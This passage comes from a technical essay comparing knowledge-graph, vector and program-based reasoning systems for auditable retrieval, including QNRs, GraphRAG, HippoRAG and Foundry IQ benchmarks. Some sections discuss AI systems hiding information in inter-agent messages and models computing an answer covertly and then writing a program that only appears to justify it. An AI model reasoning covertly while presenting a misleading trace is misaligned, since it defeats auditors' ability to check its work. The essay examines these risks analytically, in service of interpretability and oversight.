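| recall cancelled | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.96 | No | Yes |
| on sale | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | No | No |

The second row shows the benefit and the third shows the danger. The numbers are invented, but Frias's reversed drug instructions scored just as high.

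Variables can change in the same way. In ordinary logic, the p in the recall rule is either empty or stands for a particular part. Drexler proposes values that a program can narrow down gradually. One document might describe the faulty part as a valve 10 to 20 millimetres wide, and another might describe it as brass and 15 to 30 millimetres wide. Unification, the operation that makes two expressions match, would combine these descriptions into a brass valve 15 to 20 millimetres wide. If the second document gave a width of 25 to 30 millimetres, strict unification would fail, but an approximate version might accept the two ranges as close enough.

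Because soft matching works with continuous numbers, training can improve it. In *Learning Invariants through Soft Unification*, Cingillioglu and Russo propose a neural network that learns from examples which words to treat as variables. It is meant to discover patterns such as "if someone went somewhere then they are there" without a programmer marking "someone" and "somewhere" as variables.

Soft matching lacks some of the guarantees that make long derivations safe. If a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c, but a can be similar to b, and b to c, without a being similar to c. For example, if three vectors are spaced 25 degrees apart in a plane, neighbours have a similarity of 0.91 and pass the test, but the first and third are 50 degrees apart and have a similarity of only 0.64. A program that repeatedly replaces a status with a similar one can therefore end up with a status very different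 from the first, even though every step passed the test.

Someone also has to decide how to combine the scores. If ten steps each have a score of 0.96, multiplying the scores gives 0.66, while taking the lowest gives 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, the conclusion fails if the scores are multiplied but passes if the lowest is used.

A program can still rerun the calculation and confirm every score, but unlike a solver's check, this doesn't establish that the conclusion follows from the premises. Names of individual things need particular care because the embeddings of "valve V7" and "valve V9" may be almost identical. A careful design would match descriptions by similarity but require the supply record and the parts list to link to the same valve node.

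### What people could read in a QNR

Drexler expects QNRs to be easier to interpret than ordinary neural networks, because building everything from nodes and links should favour separate units of meaning. He distinguishes three levels of success:

- The graph follows the meaning of ordinary sentences closely. A program can then translate it into English, with some loss.
- The graph describes something that sentences express badly, but people can understand an outline of it from a diagram or a demonstration.
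- People can recognise the topic but not the content. They might know that a graph is about stars and not molecules, without knowing what it states about them.

He calls the last of these the worst plausible case. The company could tell that a record concerned heater H2 and a recall, but not whether the recall was still in force. An engineer could find and delete every record about H2 but couldn't correct one, because only the store's index would be readable.

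To keep a QNR's meaning close to language, developers could train a system to translate English into a QNR and back. If "heater H2 contains valve V7" comes back unchanged, the graph has preserved that statement. But its vectors may also contain information that the translation leaves out, so a perfect round trip doesn't prove that people have read everything that influences the system.

Neither the prospectus nor the post reports an experiment, so the expectation that a graph's structure will lead to understandable nodes is a hypothesis. Training could make the nodes more or less readable than Drexler hopes.

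When another commenter worried that AI systems talking to each other in human language would learn to hide information in it, Drexler agreed that human language doesn't guarantee that people can interpret a message. He saw strong advantages in replacing words with vectors. He thought other AI systems could probably explain the vector messages, but considered it "unwise to rely on" such explanations. He considers it more important for people to understand the plans that systems propose than the process that produced them. On this view, the company should demand a clear case for contacting Acme, even if the systems that prepared it exchanged vectors that nobody read. The case need not accurately reflect how the systems reached their answer.

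### Does the hard part just move?

The main objection in the discussion of the 2022 post came from a commenter who called it "conservation of computation". It goes roughly as follows:

1. A powerful network that learns freely will probably represent the world in complicated ways that don't fit a simple graph.
2. Those representations are useful, which is why the network learned them.
3. Suppose developers require the network to use a simple graph of understandable pieces, and it can still do everything it could before.
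4. Then it is probably still doing the complicated computation, in whatever parts the developers left unconstrained.

The commenter added that developers who try to prevent this are working against the learning algorithm, and are less likely to succeed as the algorithm gets stronger. The commenter still thought QNRs could give a useful outline of what an AI system knows.

The vectors in QNRs are large enough for this to happen. A vector of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each holds 16,000 bits, as much as 2,000 characters of plain text. A network couldn't use all of that space efficiently, but it would need only a little to record in H2's vector that Acme is the firm to contact. The three links would then appear to be the reasoning, even though the answer came from the vector.

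The argument isn't a proof, because its third step assumes that the system loses no ability, but some developers might accept a weaker system. Some complicated computation may also be an accident of training, and a simpler method could do the same work. For example, a calculator needs far less machinery to multiply than a language model that has learned to do it.

In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler rejects the idea of a single agent with a single learning algorithm. Driving, cleaning a house and managing a factory are different tasks that separate systems can learn in parallel, and learning one of them doesn't give a system deep knowledge of quantum physics. Developers could give each system enough resources for its own task but not vastly more, and a system with a difficult problem could pass it to a specialised service. The shared store would contain most of the knowledge,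 while opaque networks would still handle skilled action and fluent conversation.

This reply reasonably answers the objection about opacity inside each service, but it is less convincing about opacity inside the nodes. A small program that only books deliveries has little room for a hidden model of the whole world. But keeping services small doesn't limit what the vectors in the store contain, and the store is meant to hold most of what people and machines know. Training can put complicated information into those vectors, and the services can learn to use it.

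Developers could measure the problem with the same kind of edits that test whether a model relies on its graph. If the system still answered "Acme" after they removed the link between H2 and V7, it must have found the connection somewhere else. They could then replace H2's vector with that of a similar heater, while keeping the links, to see whether the vector was the source.

### Vectors that change their meaning

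Another commenter pointed out that neither the prospectus nor the post mentions drift. Words change their meaning as people learn more, and researchers have observed that the brain activity representing a given thing in mice changes over time. A store that many systems use for years would also have to handle drift.

Retraining the model that produces the vectors causes the most obvious problem. Suppose the old model gave "recalled" the vector (1, 0) and the new one gives it (0, 1). The new model may work well by itself, but the similarity between its vector and the stored one is 0, so a search for recalled products finds none of the old records. The company could embed the original documents again, if it still had them. For graphs that a machine wrote without source documents, it would need a program to convert old vectors into new ones, and that program could make mistakes.

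Slow drift is harder to notice. If an update lowers the similarity between "taken back by the maker" and "recalled" from 0.91 to 0.89, a rule with a threshold of 0.9 stops applying to that heater, although nobody has edited the rule or the record. People can also start to use "recalled" differently, but the solver's exact match will still work as before, and a dictionary of terms can record what the company meant by the word.

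A fixed vocabulary of vectors would slow the drift, but newly discovered things would have no suitable vector. One review of Drexler's proposal suggests that groups would need to agree on a common space of meanings, and that adding concepts to it one at a time may give worse results than planning them together. That would make a QNR store harder to maintain than Wikipedia, where a volunteer can add an article without changing the meaning of the others.

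### A program written for the occasion

The second design uses vectors at a different stage, in a language model that reads the question, selects what is relevant and writes a small symbolic program for that one case. An ordinary interpreter or inference engine then runs the program. Unlike the world-model that Ruthenis hopes for, the program doesn't have to describe everything, so it can be short enough to read.

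Wong and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, the Model Synthesis Architecture. The language model first generates background knowledge relevant to the question, then outlines which quantities depend on which, and finally writes a probabilistic program. This kind of program specifies how likely various things are, so a computer can use it to work out what follows from an observation.

Suppose the company has lost the record of whose valve is in a heater that has started to leak. The model might write:

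```
supplier = Acme with probability 0.7, otherwise Bolt
leaks    = true with probability 0.10 if the supplier is Acme
           true with probability 0.02 if the supplier is Bolt
observe:   leaks is true
question:  is the supplier Acme?
```

The computer then applies Bayes' rule:

P(Acme | leak) = (0.7 × 0.10) / (0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.92

Anyone can repeat this calculation, and the result is guaranteed to follow from the program, but the program itself may be wrong. Perhaps Bolt's valves are mostly in older heaters, where they leak 20% of the time. Changing 0.02 to 0.20 lowers the probability that the valve came from Acme to 0.54. Running the program can't reveal this error, because the program doesn't include the heaters' age.

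Wong and colleagues tested their system on short stories about sports such as tug-of-war, in which readers judged things like an athlete's strength from match results. Some stories introduced details that a programmer could hardly have anticipated. The system's judgements matched people's more closely than the same language model's did without a program, whether the model answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first. This is evidence that the programs included many of the considerations people use. The judgements could still be wrong, since people can share a mistake, and the language model might choose considerations less well for a question about heaters.

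*PoE-World* (2025) applies a similar idea to video games, where a system has to predict what happens next. One program that covers every object and event in a game would be long and hard to write correctly. The language model therefore writes many small programs, named experts, each of which predicts one aspect of the game. The system combines their predictions by multiplication, which is what the "product of experts" in the name refers to:

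p(next) ∝ p₁(next)^w₁ × p₂(next)^w₂ × …

Each p is one expert's prediction, and each w is a weight that the system learns from observations of the game. An expert with a weight near 0 has almost no influence.

In a made-up example from Pong, a game in which paddles hit a ball, the ball has just reached a paddle. One expert knows only that balls keep moving, and gives a probability of 0.8 to going straight on and 0.2 to bouncing. Another knows about paddles and gives 0.1 and 0.9. If their weights are 1 and 2, then

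- straight on: 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008
- bounce: 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162

Dividing each number by their sum gives about 5% for going straight on and 95% for bouncing. A person can read both experts and see from the weights why bouncing got the higher probability.

The researchers gave the learned model to a planning program, which used it to play Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult game of ladders, ropes and keys. The system learned from only a short stretch of play, and its model also worked on levels it hadn't seen. Playing a game is a harder test than matching human judgements, because a wrong prediction can lose the game. But the system received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions instead of the raw picture, so other software had already recognised them.

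Each expert may be a few readable lines, but if several hundred of them affect a prediction, a reader has to consider all their weights together. A program could help by removing one expert at a time and showing which removals change the prediction.

### What remains hidden in each design

| | QNR with soft matching | Program written for one case |
|---|---|---|
| Where learned vectors do their work | In the nodes and in every match | Before the program runs, when the model chooses its content |
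| What a person can read | The links, and at least the topic of each node | Every line, if the names are clear |
| What rerunning it establishes | That the similarity scores are correct | That the answer follows from the program |
| What remains hidden | What the nodes contain | Why the model chose these variables, rules and numbers |
| How to test it | Remove a link or exchange a node's vector | Add a missing factor, or compare several programs |

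A written program is easier to check than a vector, even when the model's reasons for writing it are hidden. A reviewer who knows heaters can read the five lines about the leak and ask why they leave out the heater's age, but can't tell from the vector for H2 whether it takes age into account. The company could also ask for ten programs instead of one. If seven of them included age, the three that left it out would need a closer look, although all ten could still omit the same factor.

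The objection about hidden computation applies here too. A model could compute the answer that Acme is to blame before writing the program, then write probabilities that lead to that answer, much as the models trained on Prolog wrote programs that simply stated a number. Withholding which heater leaked until the model has written the program would make this harder.

A QNR can hold some things that a short program cannot express well, such as the appearance of a worn valve. The program can instead call a neural network in one named line, such as `valve = identify(photo)`. People may be unable to read how the network recognises V7, but an engineer can check its answers against a few hundred valves of known type, and people can still inspect the rest of the program.

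## Graph, vector and combined retrieval compared

Companies that combine graphs and vectors to search their own files mostly use a simpler design than QNRs or programs written for one case. It extends retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds passages related to a question and a language model writes the answer from them. Ordinary RAG finds the passages by comparing embeddings. The combined version has four steps:

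1. In advance, a language model extracts a graph from the documents.
2. When a question arrives, embeddings find the nodes that resemble it.
3. A program follows links from those nodes to further facts and passages.
4. A language model reads what the program has collected and writes the answer.

In the recall case, the program follows links from heater H2 to valve V7 and then to Acme, so it also collects the supply record, which vector search alone may miss.

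### GraphRAG: clusters and summaries

Microsoft researchers introduced GraphRAG in *From Local to Global* (2024) for questions about a whole collection, such as "What do our recalled products have in common?" No single passage contains the answer to such a question. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. A language model extracts a graph from chunks of the documents.
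2. The Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest. Heaters, their valves and the valve suppliers might form one.
3. A language model summarises the communities, starting with the smallest.
4. When a question arrives, the program shuffles the summaries and divides them into batches, and a language model rates how helpful each batch is.
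5. The model writes the final answer from the helpful ones.

This is GraphRAG's global search. Its local search is closer to the four steps above, because it starts from entities that match the question and collects their neighbours and the summaries of small communities.

Global search is hard to audit because its answers rest on summaries that a model wrote, often from other summaries. To check an answer that most recalled heaters contain an Acme valve, an auditor has to work down through the levels of summaries to reach a delivery note.

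Microsoft released LazyGraphRAG, a cheaper variant of GraphRAG, later in 2024. Its Foundry IQ service now also offers topics, which group passages by their existing embeddings.

### HippoRAG: a random walk from the question

In *HippoRAG* (2024), a language model extracts triples without a fixed schema to form a graph. A model then picks out the entities in each question, and embeddings match these to nodes in the graph. The Personalized PageRank algorithm scores every node by its connection to the matched nodes.

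*Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains the score as a random walk. A walker moves from node to node along randomly chosen links and regularly jumps back to the start. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

p = c·s + (1 − c)·W·p

Here p lists the scores, s marks the starting nodes, c is the chance of jumping back at each step, and W describes a move to a random neighbour. Take the chain recalled – H2 – V7 – Acme, start at "recalled" and set c to 0.5. Solving the equation gives:

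- recalled: 26/45, or 58%
- heater H2: 14/45, or 31%
- valve V7: 4/45, or 9%
- Acme: 1/45, or 2%

HippoRAG ranks passages by the total score of the nodes each one mentions. The recall notice gets 40/45, the parts list 18/45 and the supply record 5/45. An invoice for paint, which has no connection to the recall, gets 0. The supply record therefore comes third, no matter how little its wording resembles the question.

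An auditor can draw the path from "recalled" to Acme, but the path doesn't fully explain the score. If the company recalls a second product, the walker will go to that product half the time it leaves "recalled", and Acme's score will fall although nothing about Acme has changed.

*From RAG to Memory* (2025) introduced HippoRAG 2, the successor to HippoRAG. It makes more use of the original passages and adds a language model to the search, which gives an auditor one more judgement to check.

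Newer systems let a language model decide which links to follow. In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Langlais (2026) gave models a Python environment where they could query Wikidata repeatedly and store the results in variables, so that long lists didn't fill the model's input. With this environment, gpt-6-luna answered 61 of 100 questions correctly, up from 49 when it called the same search functions directly, and Qwen3.8-27B answered 74, up from 60. An auditor could rerun the saved queries, but that wouldn't show why the model chose them.

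### The same documents, with and without a graph

Two academic teams that built neither GraphRAG nor HippoRAG have compared them with vector search. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025), Han, Shomer and colleagues used passages of about 256 tokens, one embedding model and one answering model, Llama 3.1 8B. They built the graphs with GPT-4o-mini. The first two rows of the table are F1 scores, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer. The other rows are percentages of correct answers.

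| Question | Vector search | Triples only | GraphRAG, local | GraphRAG, global | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 64.8 | 34.3 | 63.0 | 54.5 | 61.0 |
| Several linked facts | 60.0 | 25.0 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 63.0 |
| Comparison | 57.6 | 22.6 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| Order in time | 30.7 | 18.7 | 50.6 | 53.3 | 49.9 |
| Answer not in the documents | 96.0 | 98.7 | 80.1 | 19.3 | 85.7 |

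Vector search was best for single facts. Local GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2 were slightly better when an answer needed several facts, and about 20 points better on questions about time.

Triples alone scored poorly because the graphs for the first two rows contained only about two thirds of the answer entities. The graphs were more useful for finding text than for replacing it, since adding the text each triple came from raised the single-fact score from 34.3 to 50.3.

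When the documents didn't contain the answer, global search recognised this only 19% of the time (last row). If nobody has recorded who supplies pump P1, such a system may well name a supplier anyway. A better graph didn't solve this. When the larger Llama 3.1 70B wrote the answers, building the graphs with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini raised local GraphRAG's overall accuracy from 71.2% to 75.1% but lowered its accuracy on unanswerable questions from 88.7% to 81.1%.

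Vector search and local GraphRAG often failed on different questions. On the dataset behind the last three rows, 13.6% of questions were answered correctly only with the graph and 11.6% only with vectors. Han and colleagues therefore tried two ways of using both methods. With the larger Llama model, choosing one method for each question improved on the best single method by 1.1%, and giving the model the results of both improved on it by 6.4%.

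*When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GraphRAG-Bench, a set of questions about old novels and medical guidelines. The scores below combine similarity to a reference answer with factual agreement. The vector search includes reranking, in which a second model reorders the results.

| Source and question | Vector search | GraphRAG | HippoRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
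| Novels: single fact | 60.9 | 49.3 | 52.9 | 60.1 |
| Novels: linked facts | 42.9 | 50.9 | 38.5 | 53.4 |
| Novels: summary | 51.3 | 64.4 | 48.7 | 64.1 |
| Medical: single fact | 64.7 | 38.6 | 56.1 | 66.3 |
| Medical: linked facts | 58.6 | 47.0 | 55.9 | 62.0 |
| Medical: summary | 65.8 | 41.9 | 59.9 | 63.1 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that graphs excel at complex tasks. HippoRAG 2 did excel at questions that link facts, but GraphRAG did worse than vector search on all three kinds of medical question. The team based the questions on facts and relations it had extracted from the texts, which may favour systems that build similar graphs.

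Retrieving more of the evidence didn't always lead to better answers. On questions about linked facts in the novels, the original HippoRAG retrieved 87.9% of the necessary evidence, compared with 64.5% for vector search, but its answers were worse. Its results also contained much more irrelevant text. In the recall case, the model might receive all three facts about Acme along with 30 passages about other heaters, and name the wrong supplier.

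Counting is difficult for all these systems if a language model has to count from the passages it receives. Han and colleagues' tests included NovelQA, which has a group of questions about how many times something happens in a novel. Vector search answered 34.0% of these correctly, HippoRAG 2 37.2% and global GraphRAG 20.6%.

### Summaries graded by language models

The evidence that GraphRAG works well for its original purpose, summarising a whole collection, is weaker than its popularity suggests. *From Local to Global* reported that GraphRAG's answers were more comprehensive and diverse than those from vector search, but a language model graded them without reference answers.

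Han and colleagues repeated this kind of grading and swapped the order in which the judge saw the two summaries. With GPT-4o as judge, the swap sometimes reversed the verdict, especially for local GraphRAG. Order also affected GPT-5.4's verdicts, but less. Verdicts were more stable for global search. The judges preferred GraphRAG for diversity and vector search for comprehensiveness, which supports only half of the original claim.

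Vector search also matched human-written summaries more closely than global GraphRAG did. But most of those summaries were about particular people or events, which global search isn't designed for. Giving the model both kinds of results didn't reliably help here.

### What the graph costs

For one dataset, Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to prepare vector search, 93 minutes for GraphRAG and 128 minutes for a plain knowledge graph. Running the searches for all the questions then took 1,724 seconds with vector search, 1,249 seconds with GraphRAG and about four hours with the plain graph.

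On a set of long documents, HippoRAG 2 used 220.6 million tokens in total, compared with 32.9 million for vector search. It was more accurate than vector search on questions that involved several documents (40.3% compared with 35.1%), but less accurate on questions about one (33.8% compared with 37.5%).

The amount of text passed to the answering model varies even more. For the novels, Xiang and colleagues report an average of 879 tokens per question for vector search, 1,008 for HippoRAG 2 and 331,375 for global GraphRAG. Elsewhere they give about 40,000 for global GraphRAG, so the exact figure is uncertain. An auditor can read 1,008 tokens in a few minutes, but even 40,000 is too much to read for every answer.

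### Microsoft's figures for Foundry IQ

In November 2026 Microsoft added knowledge graphs to Foundry IQ as a public preview. Microsoft's *Foundry IQ Knowledge Graph* (2026) reports 43% better evidence recall (the share of necessary facts that a search finds) with 52% fewer tokens than RAG alone. Microsoft describes this result as an example of layering ordinary retrieval, a graph of entities and a map of topics.

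The result evidently doesn't come from the post's more detailed test, which compared the entity graph alone with RAG on questions about company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The graph's recall was 97.3%, compared with 72.0% for RAG, a relative improvement of 35%, and it used 64% fewer tokens per answer.

The table gives the share of correct answers in that test. The question counts are calculated from Microsoft's averages, which fit a test of 46 questions divided this way or a larger test with the same proportions.

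| Kind of question | Questions | Entity graph | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and calculating | 17 | 100% | 17.6% |
| Patterns and outliers | 9 | 100% | 44.4% |
| Which source supports a claim | 7 | 100% | 28.6% |
| What a document says does not apply | 6 | 83.3% | 0% |
| Gaps and differences | 4 | 75% | 50% |
| Shared connections | 3 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

If the counts are right, the last row compares two correct answers with one. The difference on counting is too large to be chance. A plausible cause is that a count is wrong if a single item is missing, and RAG found every necessary fact for only 26.8% of the questions. However, all six kinds of question suit a graph. Baeke (2026) reports in *Notes of the week* that, in the same evaluations, the entity graph scored 98% on direct lookups of a fact and RAG scored 96%. Baeke also warns that some of the tests used few questions.

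In *How knowledge graphs work in Foundry IQ*, Baeke (2026) tried the service on 246 invented documents from a consultancy. They became 628 chunks, each requiring a call to a language model, and produced about 3,100 triples. Microsoft's token figures are per answer and don't include the tokens used in these calls. In the filings test, the graph saved about 8,500 tokens per question. If each of the 628 calls used 2,000 tokens, the graph would start to save tokens overall after about 148 such questions.

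Counting also depends on merging names correctly. Unless the user supplies a list of known entities, the service may treat "Amira" and "Amira El Idrissi" as two people. A count of the links from either one would then be too low, although every link would be correct.

### Following one answer from match to prose

*Beyond Vector Search* describes a retrieval system for financial documents that gives a path from entity to relationship to passage, which "humans can follow and audit". Vector search can explain a result only by its similarity to the query. In its makers' test of 75 questions about a report on the US economy, the graph system gave no wrong answers, and 90.7% of its answers were fully correct, compared with 72.0% for simple RAG. The paper calls this hallucination-free, but with only 75 questions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%.

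A path of this kind explains only the middle of the process. Suppose the company's system keeps this record, with made-up scores:

```
question:  Who supplied a part of the boiler that the maker took back?
start:     heater H2   similarity 0.83
           heater H3   similarity 0.81   (not used)
links:     heater H2 ── contains ──> valve V7 <── supplies ── Acme
passages:  parts list for H2; supply record for V7
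answer:    Acme supplied valve V7, whose failure led to the recall.
```

The links are easy to read, and an auditor can check each one against its passage. But nobody can explain why H2 scored 0.83 and H3 scored 0.81. With slightly different wording, H3 might have come first, and the path would have led through valve V9 to Bolt and been just as easy to read.

Similar wording is poor evidence of a connection. In *Semantic Similarity is Not Evidence*, Romanova used similarity of wording to predict which news articles the same people clicked on. It scored about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, while vectors trained on the clicks scored 0.75. The data covered one day of news, and people often read unrelated stories, so the figures may not carry over to heaters. The company could avoid relying on the match by requiring the starting heater to have a "has status, recalled" link, which a program can check.

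The final sentence has a different problem, because the valve failure it describes is in neither passage. The language model added this cause, perhaps because recalls often follow failures, and the record contains no step for it. An auditor can catch the addition by comparing the answer with the passages. To find out whether the model used the passages at all, someone would have to edit them and run the query again.

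Systems differ in how much of each step they expose:

| Step | Vector search | GraphRAG, global | HippoRAG | Foundry IQ entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Similarity score | A model's rating of summaries | Similarity between entities and nodes | A model's choice of text search, graph search or both |
| Following links | None | Communities | Scores that depend on the whole graph | Named links |
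| Text handed over | Original passages | Summaries by a model | Original passages | Triples that point to their passages |
| Writing the answer | Free prose | Free prose | Free prose | Free prose |

In Foundry IQ, each triple's record includes a confidence score. Users can skip the planning model by writing a query in the graph language GQL, which lets an auditor read the exact query used in the search.

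Correct evidence can make a wrong answer more convincing. Salesforce describes an AI agent that rejects a customer's return. The agent correctly cites the policy's 90-day limit and a purchase older than that, but the system never retrieved an exception that the customer qualifies for. A graph would help only if it contained a link to the exception and the search followed that link.

Using a graph improves accuracy on questions that need several linked facts or a complete list, though the gain depends on the system and the documents. The gain is close to zero for single facts, and no one has convincingly shown one for summaries of a whole collection. The argument that graphs make answers easier to trace rests mostly on how the systems work. Ordinary RAG lets an auditor read the retrieved passages, and a graph adds named links that show why those passages belong together. Global GraphRAG is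 harder to trace than ordinary RAG because it puts summaries between the answer and the documents.

None of these comparisons measured whether auditors catch more errors when they can see the links. A company could test this by planting wrong starting nodes, false links and unsupported sentences in 50 answers, then giving half of its auditors the passages alone and the other half the passages with the path.
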